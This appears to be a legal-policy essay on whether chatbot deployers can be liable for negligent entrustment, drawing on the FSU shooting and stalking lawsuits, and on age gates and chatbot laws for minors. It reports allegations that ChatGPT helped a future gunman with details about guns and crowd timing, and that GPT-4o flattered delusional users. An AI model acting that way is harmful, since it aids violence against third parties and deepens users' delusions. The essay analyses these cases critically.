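On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded five. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

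Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on May 10, 2026. Her lawyers had better evidence of the conversations than Doe's, because Florida police had obtained the chat logs. The *Complaint* (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of chats over several months. Many were about homework, exercise and dating. In others, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, asked about suicide and earlier school shootings, and uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns. ChatGPT identified the guns, explained how they worked, and answered questions about how many victims it takes for a shooting to make national news and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Joshi alleges that the system did not refer even that conversation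 to a human reviewer.

Other survivors have since sued. Bystanders injured by the gunfire filed the *Elizabeth Mall Complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), both dated July 14. In August, another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

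OpenAI's argument about warnings doesn't defeat an entrustment claim. American law generally doesn't require anyone to warn about or control a dangerous person without a special relationship to that person or the victim. Entrustment law requires only that a supplier stop supplying such a person. OpenAI could therefore be liable for leaving Ikner's account open even if it owed nobody a warning. But its other argument, that it could not have known, would defeat an entrustment claim if the court accepted it.

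### The two claims compared

Much of the wording of Joshi's entrustment count comes from Doe's, but the facts behind the two counts are quite different. Joshi's count even describes a duty to take care when deciding whether to "restore" access, although OpenAI had apparently never suspended Ikner.

| Element | Doe | Joshi |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the thing | OpenAI restored a suspended account, then left it open after her complaint | OpenAI left an account open |
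| Unfit user | A delusional man who was stalking his ex-girlfriend | A depressed student preoccupied with mass shootings |
| Knowledge | The weapons flag, the appeal, his emails and her notice | The chats |
| Dangerous use | Producing fake reports and encoding a threat | Planning an attack |
| Injury | Distress and damage to her reputation and career | Death |

Doe has much better evidence of knowledge, and Joshi has an injury that the tort clearly covers. Both also have to show that a chatbot is the kind of thing a company can entrust to someone.

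### Whether a chatbot is a thing

Section 390 of the Restatement covers someone who supplies a chattel, or movable thing. A ChatGPT user receives text, while the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls. Joshi's *Complaint* argues that ChatGPT is close enough to a physical product because it has an icon on the screen, takes up storage and responds to swipes. That isn't very convincing, since a bank's app has the same features and nobody would say that the bank had supplied a chattel. Her argument that the commercial code treats downloadable software as goods is better, but the downloaded app is only an interface to the model.

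The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises her ruling on speech.

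That distinction would be a problem for Doe because the reports harmed her through what they said, even though the decision to restore an account has nothing to do with ideas. *Garcia* is also one trial judge's product liability ruling at an early stage, and calling something a product for that purpose doesn't automatically make it a chattel under section 390.

Some scholars would drop the requirement of a physical object. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig have argued that a company entrusts customers' data when it passes the data to a contractor with poor security. The reasoning behind the tort seems to apply to that case, because the company chose whom to trust with something that could hurt people. But the contractor receives the data and can keep it, whereas a chatbot user never receives the model.

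Plaintiffs may find section 308 easier to use, because it also covers activities under the defendant's control. Chatting with a model on OpenAI's servers is at least an activity that OpenAI controls. Doe's *Complaint* cites neither section, but it stresses that OpenAI could suspend, restrict, terminate or restore any account, which is the sort of control section 308 requires.

### Lending, selling and restoring access

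The same control makes OpenAI look more like a lender than a seller, so the Texas rule that protects sellers would do little to protect it.

Control also makes it clearer what a supplier must do when a warning comes late. Someone who lends a neighbour a rifle hands it over once, but the deployer of a hosted model produces a new answer on its own computers each time the user sends a message. Each time Doe's stalker used ChatGPT after November 13, OpenAI already had her email and was arguably supplying him again.

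Taken that far, though, the argument covers almost any online service. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether a court could also cut off someone's Gmail account because he had misused it for crimes. The man seems to have used email for much of his harassment, and Doe could have sent the same notice to his email provider. Most people would be reluctant to make that company pay for what he sent. But an email provider only delivers what the user has written, while ChatGPT wrote the reports. A claim of this kind probably requires that the service had control, but it should also require that the service added to the danger.

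OpenAI took the account away and then gave it back, so Doe doesn't need the broad argument. A gun shop that took back a rifle over a safety concern and returned it the next day with an apology would have trouble claiming it hadn't supplied the rifle.

But if reinstatement alone were enough for liability, a company that suspends users and sometimes reconsiders would be worse off than one that never suspends anybody. The safest policy after a suspension would be to reject every appeal, yet appeals exist because automated flags can be wrong. One of the man's documents discussed 400 million suffocations in the womb every night, and text like that could plausibly have set off a weapons filter, though neither side has publicly explained what did. It makes more sense to judge the quality of the review, including what the reviewer looked at and why OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion a day after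 its careful first look. The injunction Doe wants would set a similar standard by stopping OpenAI from reversing a safety flag without a documented review and a reason.

### What OpenAI knew

Doe's evidence of knowledge is strong by the standards of earlier entrustment cases. OpenAI closed the account in response to the weapons flag, so it can hardly argue that the flag went unnoticed. An employee answered at least one of the emails in which the man sounded unwell, though the employee may not have opened the link to the report about Doe. Someone also read and answered Doe's own notice, so the problem of a warning that nobody opened doesn't arise.

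Doe's notice, like Janet Delana's call to the Missouri gun shop, named one person and explained what was wrong. But Delana mentioned a suicide attempt, whereas Doe told OpenAI about humiliation, anxiety attacks and behaviour that was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable." She did not report a threat of violence, because the explicit threats came later. After her email, further harassment was easy to foresee, but physical violence was less so.

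The weapons flag could fill that gap if someone had connected it with her email. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but courts are less consistent about combining facts that different employees hold separately. If "Jomar" in support could not see that the safety team had banned the same man in August, OpenAI would argue that nobody there knew enough to be alarmed. That would be a weak argument from a company whose business is processing information, and a jury might reject it.

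Doe also points out that the man broke OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid harassment and the profiling of individuals. Those policies are evidence that OpenAI regarded such conduct as harmful, but breaking them doesn't prove that he was dangerous, since a company may also ban conduct that is merely unpleasant.

Joshi has only the chats as evidence that OpenAI had notice. Her best argument is that ChatGPT did the job of the K-Mart clerk who served a customer too drunk to write. If an OpenAI employee had spent months answering Ikner's questions about loneliness, school shootings and guns, the company would clearly have had notice. It seems wrong for a company to avoid notice by replacing its clerks with software.

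The opposing argument is that software can answer a question without anyone forming a view of the person who asked it. If processing a message counts as knowing what it says, OpenAI knows everything that any user has ever typed. A tort meant for suppliers who know something about one particular person would then become a duty to assess every conversation. Hindsight makes that assessment look easier than it is, because the complaint picks the alarming exchanges out of hundreds of ordinary ones. Some of the most alarming came on the day of the attack, when a reviewer would have had very little time.

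A sensible middle position is that a deployer has notice once its own system has flagged a user or a person has reported him. On that view, Doe's claim survives and Joshi's probably fails. The drawback, as with gun shops, is that a company with a bad detector would know less and so have less of a duty to act. Product liability handles that problem better. Joshi's lawyers also allege that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to "connect the dots", which fits their facts better than the claim that OpenAI knew. *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a teenager's suicide, and the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada also concern what a company should do about warning signs in its users' chats.

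### What the chatbot contributed

A plaintiff must also show that access to the model helped to cause the injury. The campaign Doe described in her notice began in mid-April, seven months before November 13, so more than half of it took place before OpenAI restored the user's account. Her entrustment claim can cover only what he did afterwards. Some of that, including the voicemails and the text message, did not depend on ChatGPT, and free tools can convert a sentence into Base64. Her case is stronger on the reports, because he could not easily have written so many, or made them look so professional, without ChatGPT. She also argues that the apology for suspending him confirmed his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong.

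Causation looks harder for Joshi. The guns came from Ikner's stepmother, who is a more obvious defendant for an entrustment claim if she had reason to worry about him. Much of what ChatGPT told him was available elsewhere. According to Joshi's complaint, the shotgun he had asked about failed to fire, and he carried out the attack with the pistol. ChatGPT had described the pistol too, but it isn't obvious that he needed the help. Joshi's lawyers have a stronger argument that months of flattering conversation allegedly encouraged him, though a jury would have to infer that effect.

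### Injury without physical harm

The rule that entrustment covers only physical harm is a problem for Doe, but not for Joshi, whose husband was killed. Doe's entrustment count lists severe emotional distress, harm to her reputation and damage to her personal and professional life. The man threatened her, but her *Complaint* doesn't say that he ever touched her.

Doe could argue that her panic attacks and lost sleep are bodily harm, and some courts accept physical symptoms of distress in other kinds of negligence case. But section 390 covers distress that follows from a physical injury, whereas Doe's distress caused her physical symptoms. A court could also extend the rule because text is a different kind of dangerous thing from a gun. A writing tool is more likely to hurt people through humiliation and fear, so a rule limited to physical harm would exclude most of the ways someone can misuse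 a chatbot. That may be a good reason for a legislature to act, but extending the rule would be a large step for a trial judge, because defamation law already covers reputational harm and has its own protections for speech.

Ordinary negligence is less restrictive for Doe, because California courts sometimes award damages for distress alone when the defendant has taken on a duty to the plaintiff personally, and OpenAI told Doe that it was reviewing her report. This may be one reason her lawyers relied on negligence when they asked for the restraining order. The physical-harm rule also matters less for such an order, since it was meant to prevent an attack that had not happened.

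### The free-speech objection

Volokh objects to a court cutting off a user, not to OpenAI doing so. A private company can close an account without raising a First Amendment problem, but a court order is government action. Volokh cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* and *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court limited how officials may press private companies to act against other people's speech. The man was not a party to Doe's case and had no chance to be heard. Doe's lawyers did not discuss his rights in their application. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, which relies on notes by Volokh's research assistant, the judge did not discuss them either.

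OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI argued that barring a man from using ChatGPT for any purpose, including looking things up, was too broad in the same way.

The comparison with *Packingham* is weak. That law barred a whole class of people, including some who had finished their sentences, from a large part of the internet. Judge Kahn's order covered one man and one company's service for about three weeks, after evidence that he had used the service to harass someone. He could still have used another chatbot. Volokh allows that some emergency order may be justified, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. This case fits that description only partly, because a court had found the man incompetent to stand trial, but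 he had not been convicted and the charges had been dismissed by then.

His procedural point is much better. A court should not take away someone's access for long without telling him and letting him respond. It could fix this by giving him notice before any longer order. It could also consider a narrower order, such as requiring OpenAI to refuse requests about Doe, although he might get around that by using a different name for her.

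Damages raise the problem in a milder form, because they give companies a reason to close accounts without ordering them to. A deployer that may owe millions for keeping a dangerous user, and almost nothing for banning a harmless one, will ban too many people. Requiring actual knowledge about a particular user limits that pressure, which is another reason not to treat every stored chat as notice.

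AI companies also argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, so courts can't impose liability for it. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, citing earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News. Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." But Fox 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that she found the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her scepticism with a Georgia state judge's decision in *Walters v. OpenAI* earlier the same year.

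Her doubts may not last. People read a chatbot's answers for the same reasons they read anything else, and it would be strange if an accurate account of a historical event lost all First Amendment protection because software wrote it. Plaintiffs would be safer arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect the words at issue, or that their claim isn't about words. The first argument helps Doe, since threats are unprotected and false statements about a private person get limited protection. It helps Joshi less, because a newspaper could lawfully print when a student union is busy or how the media cover shootings.

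The second argument is that entrustment concerns the decision to give a known person access, not what the model then writes. This is only partly right, because most of a chatbot's danger, unlike a rifle's, comes from its text. A rule about who may use a chatbot is therefore also a rule about who may read what it writes. The argument is stronger when the model acts as a tool, for instance to produce harassing documents in bulk or break into a computer, than when it answers a question.

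### Which facts fit the tort

An entrustment claim would fit best if a deployer knew who the user was, had a specific and credible warning that he might hurt someone, and restored his access anyway, and he then used the model to cause physical harm. Doe's allegations include nearly all of this. If her stalker had used ChatGPT to find her new address and then attacked her, her case would look much like the one against the Missouri gun shop. As things stand, she may do better with ordinary negligence, even though her evidence of what the deployer knew is what an entrustment plaintiff would want.

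The case is weaker if the deployer receives a credible report and leaves the account open, because the plaintiff has to argue that continuing service counts as a new supply. That seems a reasonable extension, given how much control a hosted service keeps. The case is weaker still if the only warning is in chats that no person has read and no system has flagged, as Joshi alleges. To accept her entrustment claim, a court would have to decide that a company knows what its model has processed. A judge who wants to avoid such a broad ruling can let her product liability claims go forward instead.

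Negligent entrustment fits worst when a deployer releases a model to millions of strangers. The deployer can be certain that some of them will misuse it, but under *Soto* that is not enough without a reason to suspect a particular user. If GPT-4o was too eager to agree with delusional users, as both complaints allege, the fault was in the model, not in the choice of user. With an open-weight model, there may be no account to close. Children are the main exception, since age alone may make a user unfit.

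## Age gates for minors

A child-access prevention law covers every child below its age limit, and the Restatement lists youth first among the traits that can make a person unfit to receive a dangerous thing. Neither requires evidence about the particular child. This shortcut is easy to justify for guns, because an ordinary child may well misjudge a loaded pistol and a careful 12-year-old loses very little when a parent locks it away. Both bodies of law also leave room for adults who know the child to decide about access, through the hunting exceptions in storage statutes and the suggestion in *Moning v. Alfono* that shops could sell slingshots only to adults.

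The argument is weaker for chatbots because so many children use them for ordinary things. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used one. Most of them presumably come to no serious harm, and a ban would deprive them of help with homework, among other things. The entrustment cases suggest asking whether an ordinary member of a group is likely to misuse what they are given, and an ordinary 14-year-old is unlikely to misuse an algebra tutor.

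Being a minor may well make someone unfit to use a chatbot that plays a devoted lover. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suicide case, a character based on *Game of Thrones* told a 14-year-old boy to "stay loyal to me" and not to entertain other women's romantic interest, according to the court record quoted in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). An ordinary 14-year-old could become attached to such a character.

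The gun analogy supports excluding minors from some services and features, such as romantic companions, and giving them a restricted version of the rest. It also supports letting parents loosen some restrictions, as they can when they take a child hunting. Applying these restrictions depends on knowing which users are minors.

### How a deployer can estimate age

The cheapest form of age assurance is self-declaration, which asks users for their birth year. A 13-year-old can get through by entering a false one, so it mainly stops children who answer honestly.

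A deployer can also predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that looks at how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the method can correct a false birth date. But it needs some history, and there is little for a new account and even less for someone who chats without signing in.

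Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing to identify them. A document check is more precise, because it reads the birth date from a passport or driving licence and compares the photograph with a live selfie. But it collects the most sensitive information and excludes adults who have no suitable ID.

The newest approach is to collect the user's age on the phone or computer itself. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the device then gives each app an age bracket. EPIC, a privacy group, lists the act as taking effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws don't require parents to approve downloads, whereas Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have put duties on app stores, according to Inside Privacy's *State and federal developments in minors privacy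 in 2026* (2026). The age entered on a device is still unverified, but a parent setting up a child's first phone has less reason to lie than the child does and only has to answer once.

### How often the software is wrong

The best public measurements of age checks are for software that estimates age from faces. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested six algorithms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. One test copied "Challenge 25", a rule under which some shops ask alcohol buyers for ID if they look younger than 25. On one set of photographs, the algorithms wrongly passed 4.7% to 35.3% of underage people, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. For 13- to 16-year-olds, the average error in estimated age ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years.

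The software has improved since then. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that by October 2024 the best average error for that age group was 1.88 years. But the same algorithm recognised only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds as belonging to the group, and it wrongly let in 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12. A two-year error matters much more on a service with a cut-off at 18, where many users are 16 or 20, than in a shop trying to spot a 40-year-old.

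Suppose a deployer keeps minors out of an adult service with software that estimates age from faces. The estimates are off by two years on average, which is close to the best NIST result for teenagers, and the errors follow a bell curve. The deployer has to choose how old a face must look before the software lets the person in.

| Estimated age needed to enter | 16-year-olds wrongly admitted | 20-year-olds wrongly blocked | 25-year-olds wrongly blocked |
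|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 21% | under 1% |
| 21 | 2% | 66% | 5% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 98% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 21 keeps out about nine-tenths of the 16-year-olds who were getting in, but triples the number of 20-year-olds turned away. The software is equally accurate at both thresholds. Real software also makes more large errors than a bell curve implies. In the table, almost no 16-year-old passes for 25, yet the best algorithm in NIST's first round let 4.7% of underage people do so.

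The right threshold for an age gate depends on what happens to the people it flags. If they can show ID, a wrongly flagged adult loses a few minutes and some privacy. If the gate moves them to a restricted version that still answers most questions, the adult loses even less, so a deployer can be cautious. A gate that shuts people out with no appeal needs to be much more accurate.

Less is known about how accurately behaviour predicts age. OpenAI says on its help page that its system isn't perfect but gives no error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Sherwood News. The Decoder, summarising the same report, put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so a 12% error rate would give some 12 million minors the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection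 feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, with adults stuck in teen mode.

Even a low error rate would put many adults in teen mode, because adults greatly outnumber minors on ChatGPT. It has over a billion weekly users, so perhaps 900 million are adults. If the system wrongly flagged 5% (an invented figure) of them as minors, it would misclassify 45 million adults. With 88 million minors correctly flagged, about a third of the accounts in teen mode would belong to adults.

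### What deployers do now

OpenAI has chosen to give a restricted version to anyone its model estimates to be under 18. This teen mode reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. When the company isn't confident of a user's age, it defaults to teen mode. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age with a selfie or an ID.

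OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on August 18, announced study features, break reminders and more parental controls. A parent who links accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations", but can't read the conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

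Character.AI, the company the boy's mother sued in *Garcia*, went further. It announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, while still letting them use characters to make videos and stories. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its Claude app and has said that it disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors, including people who mention their age in conversation. Google gives teenagers a restricted version of Gemini and lets parents open it to children under 13 through supervised accounts. These policies fit the products fairly well, because a general assistant can still help with subjects like chemistry without offering a relationship, which is most of what a companion app provides.

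The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside test of these gates, giving OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. The institute is part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from technology companies. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play, but test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

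Part of that failure may be an artefact of the test, since the testers were presumably adults and a system that looks at habits might have been right to classify their accounts as adult. That doesn't excuse ignoring a direct statement of age, which a shop assistant would be expected to remember at the till. OpenAI says it automatically places users in teen mode if they state an age between 13 and 17, but that promise means little if it covers only the sign-up form.

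The parental alerts did no better. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who links an account and hears nothing could reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong, which may be worse than having no alerts.

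### What the law requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 U.S. states. The main rules differ in how much they restrict, and even more in what counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What minors get | What counts as knowing their age |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Reminders and limits on sexual content | The operator knows the user is a minor |
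| California SB 1119 | Signed, with main duties from July 2027 | A restricted version that parents can adjust | A device signal or other age determination; otherwise everyone counts as a child |
| Federal GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | No AI companions | Age verification; as introduced, a typed birth date would not do |
| Australia's industry codes | In force | No sexual or self-harm content | Age assurance beyond self-declaration |

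SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many interactions. Its duties to children start only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never tries to find out has few duties to them. Once it knows, the operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). In February 2026, the Age Verification Providers Association's *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026) found that the few existing state laws relied on "actual knowledge" and that no state required everyone to verify their age in advance.

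California first considered something closer to exclusion. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared it would amount to a ban on children's use of these chatbots. That was a fair reading, since almost any chatbot can occasionally be prompted to produce something harmful.

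SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, deals with the knowledge problem more cleverly. The law is called Adam's Law, apparently after the teenager whose parents brought *Raine v. OpenAI*. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator either to determine each user's age, starting with the device signal, or to give every user the protections meant for children. An operator therefore no longer benefits from not knowing a user's age, because it must treat that user as a child.

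The restricted version has to start with these settings, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway from age 16
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to be conscious, or telling the child to hide their use of it from a parent. Parents must be able to switch off access for a child under 16. If no parent links an account, the settings stay as they are. An operator that treats everyone as a child can't relax the settings for an adult until it actually knows the user is an adult. An adult who refuses every age check with such an operator is therefore limited to two hours a day.

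Most of the law's duties fall only on operators that admit children, so a company can avoid the risk assessments and parental controls by excluding them. It would still have to determine users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. A small company may well exclude children even if its product is good for teenagers. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, although the replacements don't begin until July. An earlier draft contained a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors, according to CalMatters' bill history, but the enacted version has specific requirements instead.

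Nine other states passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026: Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut, Colorado and Hawaii. Inside Privacy finds that most require operators to tell minors they are talking to a machine, and that many require measures against sexual content and ban techniques that foster emotional dependence. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require parental tools for all users under 18. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require them for children under 13, and for teenagers where the risks justify it. These laws generally cover services designed for companionship, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a general assistant that some teenagers use as a friend.

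In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and make it a crime to knowingly offer them companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30. The House prefers lighter rules. In June it passed a children's online safety package, 267 to 117, without the duty of care that many senators want, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). When the chatbot part left committee, it required disclosure, breaks after three hours of continuous use, and mental-health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators calling the House package "toothless."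 The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a common text.

Australia requires more than any American law in force. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by its online safety regulator have required AI companion services to check ages before allowing sexually explicit conversations or content that encourages self-harm. The regulator can seek fines of up to A$49.5 million.

### Whether age gates reduce harm

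Nobody appears to have published a study of whether chatbot age gates reduce suicide, self-harm or other injuries among children. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how a product behaves, which is closer to checking whether a gun safe opens without its key than to counting deaths before and after a storage law. NIST's figures also measure the software rather than its effects on children.

Age gates for chatbots would be harder to study than gun storage laws. Gun researchers could compare states because each storage law applies only within its state. A chatbot company usually changes its product for the whole country at once, which leaves no comparison group, and it may do so before any law takes effect. Youth suicide is also so rare that decades of data left the effect of storage laws on it uncertain. The more promising approach would be for companies to introduce the restricted version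 to randomly chosen accounts first and measure more common events, such as late-night use or conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced its August features to teen accounts gradually, so it may already have some of this data.

For now, the case for age gates rests on how they are expected to work. That is a stronger justification for measures that are easy to adopt and reverse than for a ban.

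### Circumvention, privacy and lost help

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying ineffective ideas from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. She would rely on parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She is right that many teenagers will get around an age check by lying about their birthday, using a parent's account or moving to an app without one. In the averted-harm formula, these workarounds lower the share of attempts that the gate stops and raise the share of people who find another route.

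But the parental controls she prefers fail in similar ways. They protect only children whose parents turn them on, and gun owners' record with locks suggests that many parents won't. A default, like Britain's change of gas supply, works without anyone at home having to act. It can also help a child who could easily evade it, because many users never change a default. A 15-year-old, for example, may not bother to open a second account just to get push notifications back.

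Privacy is a more serious objection, because a deployer has to check adults too in order to find the minors. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals over age. OpenAI's arrangement reduces this risk, because the outside company that does the check, Persona, deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. Predicting age from behaviour requires no documents, but the company has to analyse the habits of people who never agreed to an age check. A device signal reveals the least, since the app learns only an age bracket.

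That suggests an order for using the methods. A deployer can start with the device signal and its own age prediction, put users whose age is in doubt in the restricted version, and ask for a selfie or ID only from those who want to leave it. Only a minority of users then provide documents, and they do so by choice.

The loss of help is harder to measure. A teenager who can't talk to his parents about being bullied, or about the parents themselves, may ask a chatbot first. SB 1119 provides that its restrictions don't stop a chatbot from giving a child appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, but its time limits have no exception for a crisis. A 16-year-old who has spent most of his two hours on homework might reach the limit while describing a plan to hurt himself. An operator would be wise to let that conversation continue at least until it has connected him with a helpline,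 and the legislature should state clearly that operators may do so.

### Free speech and age checks

Chatbot users can challenge age checks under the First Amendment, much as gun owners can challenge storage rules under the Second. The leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. A trade group for the adult industry sued, arguing that the checks deterred adults from viewing material they had a right to see.

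The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' protected speech on the basis of its content. Under that test, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

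*Paxton* strongly supports age checks for sexual role play with a chatbot. It gives much less support to age checks for everything a chatbot can discuss, because most of that is speech that children have a right to receive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. A total ban on AI companions for minors would have to survive a challenge based on *Brown*. Its defenders could argue that the danger comes from a product that simulates a relationship, not from any idea it expresses. Some of SB 1119's rules, such as the limits on memory and notifications, fit that argument well. The rule against excessive praise is more vulnerable because it restricts what the chatbot says.

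Recent decisions favour the states for now. In July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to block Texas's app-store law while an appeal continues, and a federal appeals court has let Ohio enforce its law on parental notification for social media. These rulings are interim, so they don't settle how courts will treat chatbots. Civil-liberties groups have criticised the GUARD Act as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Companies can still adopt the same restrictions voluntarily.

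### What parents and deployers should each do

Storage laws put the duty on the gun owner, usually a parent, because nobody else can lock up the gun. With a chatbot, both the parent and the deployer can restrict access, but each lacks information the other has. The parent controls the home and often the phone, and knows whether a particular 15-year-old is sensible or struggling. The deployer controls the account and the model's behaviour, and its software processes every conversation.

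*Garcia* shows how limited a parent's control can be. The boy's parents had confiscated his phone, but he got around that before his last conversation with the character. Unlike his parents, the company could have stopped the character from telling him to come home to it.

The deployer should therefore be responsible for which version a user gets by default. It should give the restricted version to anyone who is probably a minor, and act when a user says he is one. For romantic companions, it should require better evidence of age than a typed birth date. If a child reaches the model through another company's app, that company should check the user's age, and the model's developer should provide the settings for a restricted version.

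Parents should decide how far to loosen or tighten the settings, since a rule that suits most 13-year-olds will be too strict for some 17-year-olds. They should also enter a child's true age when they set up a phone, but this modest duty should not carry criminal penalties like those in child-access laws. A parent who leaves out a loaded gun creates a danger that any adult can recognise, while one who lets a child use a homework assistant usually does not. A parent who knowingly gives a troubled child an adult account on a sexual companion app is closer to someone who recklessly provides a gun, but the deployer should still act if the conversations make the child's age obvious.

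The federal CHATBOT Act would build its protections around parental control. Mullin (2026) objects to this approach in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Some parents are absent, and a few are a danger to their children. SB 1119's emergency rules deal sensibly with dangerous parents. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator may notify a linked parent only if that doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead.

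## Detecting vulnerable or dangerous users and acting on the signs

An age limit lets a deployer act without knowing anything about the individual child. No comparable rule exists for adults, so a deployer that wants to protect a suicidal adult or restrict a violent one has to detect the risk from what that person types. The law could require deployers to look for warning signs, limit what a user who shows them can do with the model, and tell somebody who can step in.

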